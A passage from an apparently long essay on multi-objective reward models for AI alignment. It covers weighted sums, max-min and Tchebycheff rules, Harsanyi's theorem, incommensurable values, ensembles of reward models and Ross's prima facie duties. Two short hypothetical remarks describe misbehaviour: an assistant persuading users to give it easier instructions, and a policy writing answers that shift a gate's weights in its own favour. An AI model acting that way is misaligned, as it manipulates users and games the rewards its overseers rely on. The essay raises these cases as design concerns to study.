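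Qiu and colleagues prove in general that, among policies that may randomise, positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Positive weights can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if only deterministic policies are allowed.

People sometimes prefer unsupported points. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner with three sites. Two are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has a modest amount of both. No pair of prices would make the third site the most valuable, but the owner may still prefer it, perhaps to satisfy clients with different interests. An owner who chooses it is using a rule other than a weighted sum.

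The max-min rule ranks options by their lowest score, and so it selects B, whose lowest score is 0.45. A related rule, named after the mathematician Chebyshev (the papers write "Tchebycheff"), starts from the best score achievable on each principle separately, multiplies each shortfall from it by a weight, and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_i \; \lambda_i \,\big(\text{best}_i - \text{score}_i(\pi)\big)$$

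The best score on each principle here is 0.9. B falls short by 0.45 on both, while A and C each fall short by 0.8 on one. The rule selects B with equal weights, and also with any other weight on helpfulness between 0.36 and 0.64.

| Option | Weighted sum, equal weights | Lowest score | Largest shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
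| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between A and C, by its average scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Qiu and colleagues favour the Tchebycheff rule because it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise, and because it gives finer control. If mixtures of A and C are available, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness produces a policy that gives A 60% of the time, and a weight of 0.7 raises that to 70%. The rule still needs weights, but they don't specify how much of one objective to give up for a gain in another.

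Max-min has no weights to adjust, and it reaches less of the front. It can also tie a policy with one that dominates it, as in Grand-Clément's example of policies with scores of (1, 1) and (1, 2). At least one of the policies max-min ranks highest is always Pareto-optimal, but a developer may need a second step to find it, such as choosing the one with the highest total score.

### Average scores or individual answers

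The coin toss is best under max-min only if the rule applies to average scores. Each user who asks the question still receives either A or C, and each of those scores 0.1 on one principle. If the rule applies to every answer separately, the order reverses:

$$\min(\text{average scores}) = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{average of}\;\min(\text{scores}) = 0.1$$

B gets 0.45 either way. The distinction doesn't matter for a weighted sum, because averaging before or after summing gives the same number, but it can change the result under any other rule.

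Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a spacecraft that has to make a delivery and return as quickly as possible while succeeding in at least 88% of missions. The best fixed plan succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. A mixture of two plans does better, succeeding 90.25% of the time and taking 13.2 units on average. It uses a fast, risky teleporter on the way out and a safe, slow route back in 65% of missions, and the safe route both ways in the other 35%. But no single mission matches those averages. The teleporter plan averages 8.5 units and fails 15% of the time, while the safe plan always succeeds and takes 22.

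Vamplew and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the situation. A patient undergoes a treatment once and cares about its outcome, so the rule should apply to each case. A company running thousands of deliveries may care only about the average. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be unacceptable however good the averages are.

Assistants face both situations. The policy with shares of 38%, 23% and 38% averages 0.49 on each principle, which looks balanced in a report, but 77% of its answers score only 0.1 on one of the two. A cautious answer to one user does not make up for a harmful answer that injures another.

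A developer who cares about each answer can use the lower of its two scores as an ordinary single reward. The best policy then always gives B. No weights make this policy optimal, because its average scores are worse than the coin toss's. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only policies that are Pareto-optimal on average scores. The developer can accept the proof and still reject the weights by arguing that averages leave out something important.

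### Why papers disagree about the shape of the front

Qiu and colleagues prove that the attainable scores form a convex polytope. But Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex Pareto fronts, and treat this as a serious problem for language models. Both can be right, because the shape of the set of attainable scores depends on which policies are available. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization*, state the general result that weighted sums can trace the whole boundary of a convex set, but that nonconvex sets require other methods.

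The convexity proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available. This is true of the set of all possible policies, but it may not be true of the policies that one network of a given size can represent, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their probabilities. The front for that network could then have a dent, and maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights would not select the policies inside it. The developer could fill the dent by keeping two networks, one from each side of it, and sending each request to one of them at random.

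Having many prompts has much the same effect as randomising. If a thousand similar questions all offer A and C, a policy can answer half with A and half with C and average (0.5, 0.5) without any random choice. A policy can also alternate over time. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third if the agent values each step's reward more than half as much as the previous step's.

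Lu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complicated, non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its scores. That relation alone does not make the front non-convex. If a network's only parameter controls how often it gives answer A instead of C, its average scores lie on the straight line between the scores of the two answers, however irregularly they respond to the parameter. The irregularity mainly makes it harder for training to find the optimum.

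Their results are compatible with that explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. In one comparison with fixed-weight training, they scaled the reward up or down depending on whether the latest version of the model had extended the front. Averaged over the non-dominated versions from each run, this raised accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805 and clarity from 0.977 to 0.988, and cut length from 837 to 827 tokens. If training with fixed positive weights had reached its optimum, no other policy of that network could have beaten it on all three objectives. The improvement therefore suggests that the fixed-weight run stopped short of the front, and it is little evidence of whether the front has a dent.

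### From one choice to every choice

The hyperplane argument shows that some weights fit a given choice after the fact. The claim that one set of weights fits every choice a developer makes is much stronger. If a developer chooses policies by max-min on average scores, some weights fit each choice, but no single set fits them all.

Suppose a developer applies max-min separately to two questions. The first offers A and C, and max-min selects an even mix, which is optimal only under weights of (0.5, 0.5). The second offers A and an answer E with scores of (0.3, 0.5). Max-min now selects A 20% of the time and E 80% of the time, for average scores of (0.42, 0.42), and this mix is optimal only under weights of (0.4, 0.6). No single preference vector fits both choices, since weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have selected A every time on the second question.

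This inconsistency makes the result worse if the averages over both questions are what matters. The two choices average (0.46, 0.46). The developer could instead have answered the second question with A every time and the first question with C 90% of the time, for an average of (0.54, 0.46). That is more helpful and just as harmless, because it gains harmlessness on the question where doing so means giving up less helpfulness.

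The same reasoning applies to a gate like ArmoRM's, which changes the weights from prompt to prompt. A policy that is Pareto-optimal on scores averaged over all prompts is optimal on every prompt under the same preference vector, so a gate will generally lead to a policy that is not Pareto-optimal in this sense. Defenders of gates can reply that averaging across prompts is a mistake if a point of harmlessness matters more on some prompts than on others and the scores do not reflect this. The disagreement is then about what the scores mean, which the theorem cannot settle.

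Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, similarly distinguish making one policy optimal from ranking all policies. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and action. They show that for any one policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. If the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, it can only express rules that are fixed weighted sums of the original rewards. They care about the ranking because training in complex settings rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

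A and C show why max-min fails this test. Both have a lowest score of 0.1, so a reward that reproduces the max-min ranking must give them the same value. A coin toss between them then has that same average reward, but max-min ranks it far above both.

Skalse and Abate prove the same, apart from trivial cases, for three other rules: strict priority, where the second principle only breaks ties on the first; counting how many thresholds a policy meets; and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another. Constrained training handles the last of these with a multiplier that it adjusts as it goes. The trivial case for max-min is when one principle's score is never higher than any other's, so only that principle matters. These results all concern rules applied to a policy's average scores. They do not rule out a reward equal to the lower of an answer's two scores, which produces a different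 ranking.

### Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives a reason for using the same weights everywhere. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates it for policies. The theorem applies to several people's preferences or one person's competing interests, and it has two main assumptions.

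First, each set of preferences, including the combined one, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Preferences must be consistent and must not jump abruptly as probabilities change. They must also satisfy independence: if you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it when each comes with the same chance of getting some third option instead. Second, if every individual preference is indifferent between two options, the combined preference must be indifferent too. It follows that the combined value is a weighted sum plus a constant:

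$$V(\pi) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

The weights are the same for every policy and every situation. The theorem does not determine their values, and with only these assumptions some could be negative. Pitis accepts this deliberately, so that the combined preference can oppose a sociopath's when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger assumption, that the combination must favour whatever everyone favours, makes the weights positive.

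Max-min violates the independence axiom, which implies that someone indifferent between A and C should also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between them. A defender of max-min can answer that the coin toss is better because it gives neither principle all the influence. The opposing argument is that the user still receives either A or C, and the toss makes neither answer better. Pitis acknowledges that the axiom is disputed. Harsanyi's theorem needs it to get from the weak result about individual choices to the strong one about all choices, so anyone who rejects the axiom is left with only the weak result.

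### Different beliefs and different time preferences

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch gives an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about them. They share a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if the tint is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

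A robot that keeps fixed weights after looking at the cake cannot carry out this agreement. It gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below a third, gives Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds, and splits the cake in between. To follow a Pareto-optimal policy, the robot has to, in effect, settle a bet between them by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot observed. If the weights start equal, a red tint moves them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

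Weights still exist here in the weak sense, since equal weights fit the whole agreement when each person judges it by their own beliefs beforehand, but they don't stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) includes the same result and recovers Harsanyi's formula when the parties share their beliefs, because every observation then multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Pitis objects that this kind of bargain can be bad for the group if the machine knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together instead. The problem arises when separate scores stand for different people or institutions, but less clearly when they stand for principles such as honesty and helpfulness, which have no beliefs of their own.

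Pitis's own result concerns time. He imagines an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and its value halves with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% a day. Adding the two gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

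The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

To follow its original plan, the agent would have to change the weights. Seen from today, tomorrow's play has lost half its value and tomorrow's work only a tenth, so tomorrow's weights on play and work should be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9. With those weights, working from then on scores slightly higher than playing for another day, 2.70 to 2.68. Pitis proves that if objectives may lose value over time at different rates, no combined preference can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and also remain consistent with earlier plans. His remedy makes the reward depend on the agent's history, which requires one extra parameter per objective.

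This hardly matters for a chatbot that receives a single reward after a complete answer. It could matter for an agent on a long project, if speed brings reward immediately and careful documentation brings it months later.

### Is a single reward enough?

These results bear on an older dispute about whether a single number can express every goal. Roijers and colleagues discuss the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, argued that maximising reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which argued that some aspects of intelligence require several rewards, and that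 even where a single reward could produce intelligent behaviour, relying on it would create unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct.

The mathematics supports each side on a different point. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can make any one policy optimal if that policy always acts the same way in the same situation. Claims about which behaviour a single reward can lead to are therefore hard to refute with examples of conflicting goals. But a single Markovian reward cannot rank average scores the way max-min, strict priorities or minimum standards do, and imperfect training depends on such rankings.

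A single reward can express more goals if it depends on the whole history, but Roijers and colleagues warn that this can enlarge the problem until it becomes intractable. A proof that a suitable reward exists also doesn't help developers find it before they train.

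## Philosophical arguments about values that cannot be ranked

If policies can randomise, every Pareto-optimal choice is optimal under some set of weights, but that doesn't make those weights right. Many philosophers think that values sometimes conflict in ways that no set of weights can settle. If so, a reward model that ranks every pair of answers must rank some pairs without any basis in those values. Separate scores could help developers recognise cases where no correct ranking exists.

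### The small-improvement test

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would then have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument:

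1. Neither X nor Y is better than the other.
2. X+, a slightly improved version of X, is better than X.
3. X+ is not better than Y.
4. Therefore X and Y are not equally good, since anything better than X would then be better than Y too.

Two options are incomparable, in the sense used here, if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Raz called such options incommensurable, but usage varies. Andersson and Herlitz say in *Value Incommensurability* that his test for incommensurability set the conditions on which most later research focuses.

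Some philosophers reply that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which is the case. A standard counterexample comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would probably still have been hard.

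### Three accounts of incomparable options

Ruth Chang holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and it seems wrong to call them equally creative. To show that they can still be compared, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. The premise about small steps is open to doubt, because similar reasoning would show that losing hairs one at a time never makes anyone bald.

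John Broome thinks the difficulty is only vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "redder" does when we compare a reddish orange with a series of purples. Each way of making the word precise gives a complete ranking, but nothing makes one of these ways correct. Broome once supported this view with a general principle about comparatives, but in his chapter of the Andersson and Herlitz collection he accepts a counterexample to that principle and relies on other arguments. Chang objects that stipulation can settle a vague case but not a case like this. If we decide to call a man with thinning hair bald, no further question remains, but if we decided to call the legal career better, the original question would still be open.

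Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that there is usually a range of acceptable ways to weigh the relevant considerations, each of which produces a permissible ordering of the options. On their view, one option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are incomparable if the orderings rank them differently.

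This resembles Broome's account, with orderings in place of sharpenings. But Broome thinks one of the ordinary relations holds and it is indeterminate which, while Hájek and Rabinowicz think none holds and people may reasonably prefer either option. The two accounts lead to much the same reward model design, since under both the designer replaces a single set of weights with many and looks for agreement among them.

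### Wang's argument about optimisers

The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot recognise incomparable options. Part of the argument is that Pareto incomparability, where each option wins on some principle, is a different relation. Wang's examples show how much it lumps together:

| Pair | Pareto comparison | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
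| Preventing the Holocaust, or having a piece of cake | Unranked | The first is far better |
| Two mixes of apples and oranges that a shopper likes equally | Unranked | Equally good |
| A holiday in Lisbon (cheaper), or in Barcelona (Gaudí's buildings) | Unranked | Incomparable, at least for Wang |

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Some options are incomparable, so a correct ranking has gaps.
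2. AI agents with several objectives choose by optimising, using either a weighted sum or a Pareto front.
3. A weighted sum gives every option a number. Of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, so the ranking has no gaps.
4. A Pareto front leaves gaps in the wrong places. It leaves trivial and grave conflicts equally unranked, and it cannot tell indifference from incomparability.
5. No later step in the process makes these distinctions.
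6. Therefore agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise incomparable options.

The first premise is more secure than the dispute among philosophers suggests. Even if Broome is right, a single set of weights is more precise than the values it represents. The premise fails only if one exact set of weights is correct and we don't know it.

Wang doubts that the second premise applies directly to language models, which predict text and do not choose between real holidays or careers. But it fits their reward models well. Wang points out that methods such as Constitutional AI settle trade-offs during training, when developers build the reward.

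The third premise is true of the score itself, but a developer could create gaps in the ranking by treating small differences as undecided. Suppose that differences below 0.05 count as undecided and that helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight. Answers A (0.9, 0.1) and C (0.1, 0.9) both score 0.50. A+, a slightly more helpful version of A (0.92, 0.1), scores 0.51 and is still undecided against C, as the small-improvement test requires. But the margin also leaves A+ undecided against A, even though A+ is clearly better, being more helpful and no less harmless.

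Randomness in the policy doesn't show that two options are incomparable either. A policy might give A and C equally often because they are equally good, because they are incomparable, or because training left it uncertain.

The fourth premise is correct, and Wang does not present it as a failure of Pareto methods, which are usually used to remove dominated options and leave the choice among the rest to someone else. The fifth premise is too strong. Wang's remedy is a later step that works on the same scores, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists other representations that allow gaps in the ranking, such as giving each option an interval of values instead of a single number. The conclusion therefore holds for agents that apply one fixed formula and output the highest-scoring option, but not for every method that uses several objectives.

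### How forced comparisons hide the gaps

Incomparability also affects the data used to train reward models. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after reflection. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

Suppose people find A and C incomparable and pick either half the time. They do the same with A+ and C, but they always choose A+ over A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results, because A and A+ would both need the same score as C. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting reward model ranks A+ above C and C above A, although people hold neither preference. It predicts that they will choose A+ over C 68% of the time.

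In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a related result about a robot that learns what a person wants from their choices. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, and so appear irrational to the robot. A robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too sure of what they want and considers them irrational.

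Adding an "incomparable" button would not easily solve the problem. Wang argues that few annotators could reliably tell incomparability apart from indifference or uncertainty. Separate ratings avoid part of the problem because annotators can rate each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness without deciding which answer is better overall.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's remedy borrows a comparison from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who liken permissible orderings to members of a jury. An agent would contain several reward models that give the same objectives slightly different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the agent treats the choice as hard. Wang proposes this as a concept and has not tested whether it is feasible.

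Suppose any weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. F is a new answer that is fully helpful and moderately harmless.

| Answer | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Total at weight 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| A+ | 0.92, 0.1 | 0.428 | 0.510 | 0.592 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| F | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

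Some models in the ensemble rank A above C and others rank C above A, and the same is true of A+ and C. But every model ranks A+ above A, so the ensemble passes the test that the margin failed. The ensemble can also rank some pairs that a Pareto front leaves unranked. For example, F beats C at every weight in the range, even though neither Pareto-dominates the other.

Using a range of weights does not fully separate indifference from incomparability. With two principles and more than one weight, two answers tie at every weight only if they have the same score on each principle. The shopper's two mixes of fruit would therefore count as a hard choice unless the range contained only one exchange rate. Hájek and Rabinowicz would accept this, since they call options equally good only when every permissible ordering ranks them equally.

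A reward model with separate heads can run such an ensemble with little computation, because it scores each answer once and then applies different weights to the scores. With two principles, developers need to check only the two ends of the range of weights, because the gap between two totals changes in a straight line as the weight changes. With a single-head model, they would have to train a new model for each set of weights. This advantage of separate heads does not depend on finding better weights.

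Robust optimisation, an established technique for decisions under uncertainty, also uses many possible weights, but it assumes that one set is correct but unknown, so more evidence could settle the choice. Wang's ensemble assumes that no single set is correct, so more evidence about the weights would not help.

Unanimity is a demanding rule, and it may seem reasonable to relax it. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if nearly all permissible orderings favour it. For example, if the weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, A beats C at 50% of them and A+ beats C at 53%. But a series of changes that are each almost better can end in something worse. Suppose three jurors rank four options from best to worst as follows:

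- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

A different pair of the three jurors favours each move, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4, yet all three jurors rank 1 above 4. With longer chains, this can happen even when nearly all jurors favour each step. It cannot happen in an ensemble with only two principles, because the ranking of the model with the middle weight matches every majority preference and contains no cycles. With three or more principles, an agent that revised its answer by majority vote could end up with one that every model ranks below the original.

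### Who sets the range

The ensemble's verdicts depend on the limits of the range. F beats C only when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.31, so lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.3 would turn a clear preference into a hard choice. A range from 0 to 1 would make unanimity equivalent to Pareto dominance, apart from ties, while a single weight would reduce the ensemble to an ordinary weighted sum. Somebody has to choose a range between these extremes, as the postponement thesis predicts.

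Choosing a range may still be easier than choosing a weight. People who favour weights of 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about A and C, but both can accept a range from 0.4 to 0.6. The exact limit also matters less when one answer is far ahead, as F would beat C with any lower limit of 0.31 or more.

Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest working out how much importance each ordering should have by finding numbers that fit judgements people already accept. A developer could set the limits in a similar way, by collecting comparisons that nearly everyone finds easy and discarding any weight that gives the wrong answer. The people who supply those comparisons would then have much of the influence. Wang raises a similar concern about relying on a few experts to label hard choices, because those experts would be neither representative nor democratically chosen.

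### When the system has to act

Recognising a hard choice doesn't settle it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that multi-objective methods only defer commensuration, which means putting different values on a common scale. He starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Keeping a Pareto front respects this, Spizzirri says, but when the system acts it must select one policy from the front. He sees three ways to do so:

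- The system can use implicit weights, which bring back the common scale.
- It can pick arbitrarily, which in his view abandons the claim to follow human values.
- It can ask a person each time. This doesn't scale, and a record of what the person chose still doesn't show what they ought to have chosen.

Spizzirri is right that a system must end up doing one thing, but it can select an option without judging it better than the others. Broome makes this point about Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either. The donkey could rationally have eaten from one pile without ranking them first. Likewise, a policy can be selected without anyone having endorsed the weights that fit it.

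Arbitrary picking also looks less like a failure if it happens only within a permissible range. An agent that always chooses F over C, and tosses a coin only between A and C, still follows human values wherever those values rank the options. The economist Amartya Sen defended a standard under which a choice is justified if no alternative is better, and both A and C meet it.

Andersson and Herlitz describe another standard, which permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative on some sharpening. The two standards differ on B, the balanced answer with 0.45 on both principles. The ensemble is split between B and A, and between B and C, so no available answer is better than B and Sen's standard permits it. But no weighted sum selects B, so the other standard rules it out. A developer who lets a system pick freely among permissible answers must still decide which answers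 are permissible.

Picking is also harder to defend when the stakes are high. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks it would be unfitting for Sartre's student. Chang objects to it even in the holiday case, and thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang replies that a self-driving car cannot hand over every hard choice without defeating its purpose and creating new dangers. An ensemble would at least refer fewer choices to a person, because only split decisions would need one.

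People can also deliberate until they form a preference. The student might decide what sort of son or citizen to be, and so change what matters to him. Wang argues that no known AI can revise its objectives in this way, and that giving an AI this ability could increase the risk of misalignment. It would also let machines settle trade-offs that people may want to settle themselves.

Spizzirri's wider argument is against "static" specifications, which stop changing once the system is in use. It applies less strongly to a range of weights that people can revise than to one that is fixed forever. But his three exits concern the moment when the system acts, and they arise however often people revise the range.

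### Can agents keep incomplete preferences?

Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are called incomplete. A common objection is that other people could exploit an agent with such preferences through a money pump. Suppose the agent trades A+ for C, which it does not consider worse, and then trades C for A, which it does not consider worse than C. It now has A, a less helpful version of A+. If it would pay to get A+ back, someone could repeat the cycle and keep collecting money.

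Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version of the argument as the most extensive. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that the agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would decline A after giving up A+. Sami Petersen then stated a formal rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

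These replies require the agent to take account of its past, but Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still ahead can affect what it is rational to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies seriously challenge that principle. The weights give some support to Thornley's rule, because no single weight on helpfulness favours both trades. Trading A+ for C is an improvement only if that weight is below about 0.494, and trading C for A only if it is above 0.5. Broome uses the same reasoning to conclude that a person who makes both choices has gone wrong somewhere, even if neither choice was definitely the mistake.

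Incomplete preferences may not last, even in an agent that avoids exploitation. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto. Such a committee resists money pumps because it accepts a trade only if no member loses. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members could gain by making bargains in advance, and that these bargains would tend to complete the agent's preferences.

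For example, suppose two members have helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6. One available change adds 0.5 to helpfulness and takes 0.4 from harmlessness, and another does the reverse.

| Change | Member with weight 0.4 | Member with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness +0.5, harmlessness −0.4 | −0.04 | +0.14 |
| Helpfulness −0.4, harmlessness +0.5 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Both changes | +0.10 | +0.10 |

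Each member vetoes one of the changes, so neither happens if the committee considers them separately. Accepting both would improve the total on each principle by 0.1. To get such gains, the committee has to judge whole plans instead of single choices. Once it follows a plan that leaves no such gains, its behaviour fits some fixed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. From outside, it will then look like an agent with complete preferences, although several plans may have been permissible and nothing made the chosen one best.

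An agent has less reason to bargain if it cannot foresee its later choices, or if gains in one case should not make up for losses in another.

Some researchers want AI systems to keep incomplete preferences because these could make the systems safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's later work, propose assistants that have complete preferences within each context, such as a particular user's instruction, but no preferences between contexts. Such an assistant would have no consistent reason to persuade users to give it easier instructions, whereas one that compared rewards across contexts could gain by doing so. They add that it remains unclear how to build such assistants at scale.

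## Whether a learned gate weighs duties as Ross described

Some conflicts between values may have no correct ranking, but many have better and worse answers, even though no formula identifies them. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought this was true of conflicts between moral duties, and held that which duty matters most depends on the situation. A gate, which sets a reward model's weights for each prompt, looks like a mechanical version of his idea. The two are broadly similar but differ in several details, some of which developers could change.

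### Ross's account

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Nearly everyone thinks the person should break it. Some philosophers say this is because breaking it does more good. Ross thinks it is because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing in the circumstances. To separate the two explanations, he supposes that keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. He thinks the extra unit does not justify breaking the promise, though a much larger difference might.

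Ross calls keeping promises and relieving distress prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. His list also includes making up for past wrongs, returning favours, justice, improving oneself and not harming others. He does not claim the list is complete, and he gives no fixed ranking. He thinks that not harming people is usually more binding than helping them and that promises weigh heavily, but he sees no general rules for comparing duties in a particular case. He compares deciding which duty prevails to judging a poem's overall beauty, which nobody deduces from the poem's separate merits and defects.

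Ross describes the verdict in two ways, which can give different answers. In one passage, people look for the single most pressing duty. In another, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Suppose one duty counts 0.4 against an act and two others count 0.3 each in its favour. The weightiest duty forbids the act, but the balance favours it. A gated reward model adds up contributions, so it matches the second description.

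According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross appears to accept general principles about prima facie duties but not about what to do overall. A gated reward model has a similar structure, with heads for the general principles and a gate for the particular case.

| Ross | Gated reward model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Several basic duties | Reward heads | Close, if each head scores a distinct principle |
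| How pressing each duty is in the situation | Weights computed from the prompt | Partial, because the gate does not read the answer |
| Greatest balance of rightness over wrongness | Weighted sum | Close, if contributions really add up |
| Judgement without general rules | A network with fixed parameters | Disputed |
| Regret, and a duty to make amends | Nothing in the final score | Poor |

### Weights set before the answer

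For Ross, whether an act is a duty depends on its whole nature, but ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt alone. A defender can reply that the prompt is the situation and the answer is the act. On this view, the situation determines how pressing each duty is, and the heads, which take the answer as input, measure how well the act fulfils each duty. This reply covers many cases, such as a promise the assistant made earlier in the conversation, which can be part of the prompt.

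The reply fails when the answer itself creates a new duty. Suppose a user wants help with a wedding speech. Nothing in the request suggests that harm will matter, so the gate puts 0.95 of the weight on helpfulness and 0.05 on harmlessness. One draft reveals a secret about the bride's health and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, for a total of 0.86. A discreet draft scores 0.8 and 1.0, for a lower total of 0.81.

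A gate could correct this if its input also included what it helps to score, as PrefMoE's does. But each answer would then influence the weights used to judge it, so a policy could learn to write answers that shift weight towards the principles they already do well on.

The weights must also sum to one, so a higher weight on harmlessness lowers the others. In Ross's example, by contrast, the duty to help at the accident outweighs the promise without making it less binding. The constraint does not affect how answers to a single prompt are ranked, because doubling every weight would leave their order unchanged. It can matter across prompts, because the KL penalty has the same coefficient for all of them. If two answers to a grave question differ in their scores by the same amounts as two answers to a trivial one, and the gate uses the same proportions, training favors the higher-scoring answer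 equally strongly in both cases.

Developers could let the total weight vary, but training would then raise the total where people's comparisons strongly favored one side, and people can agree almost unanimously about something unimportant.

### Do contributions add up?

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the assumption that moral considerations add up. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the objection with an example from the philosopher James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems worse than the other, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. His conclusion follows only if the difference contributes the same amount in every case.

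Philosophers use "governing function" for the rule that turns reasons into a verdict. The rule could add the reasons up, or it could let one reason change how much another counts. A gate allows some of this, since the weights on killing and letting die could vary from prompt to prompt. But among answers to the same prompt, it cannot let one quality of an answer change how much another counts.

Confidence and correctness interact in this way. Most people would rank four answers to a factual question as follows:

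1. Correct and confident
2. Correct and hesitant
3. Wrong and hesitant
4. Wrong and confident

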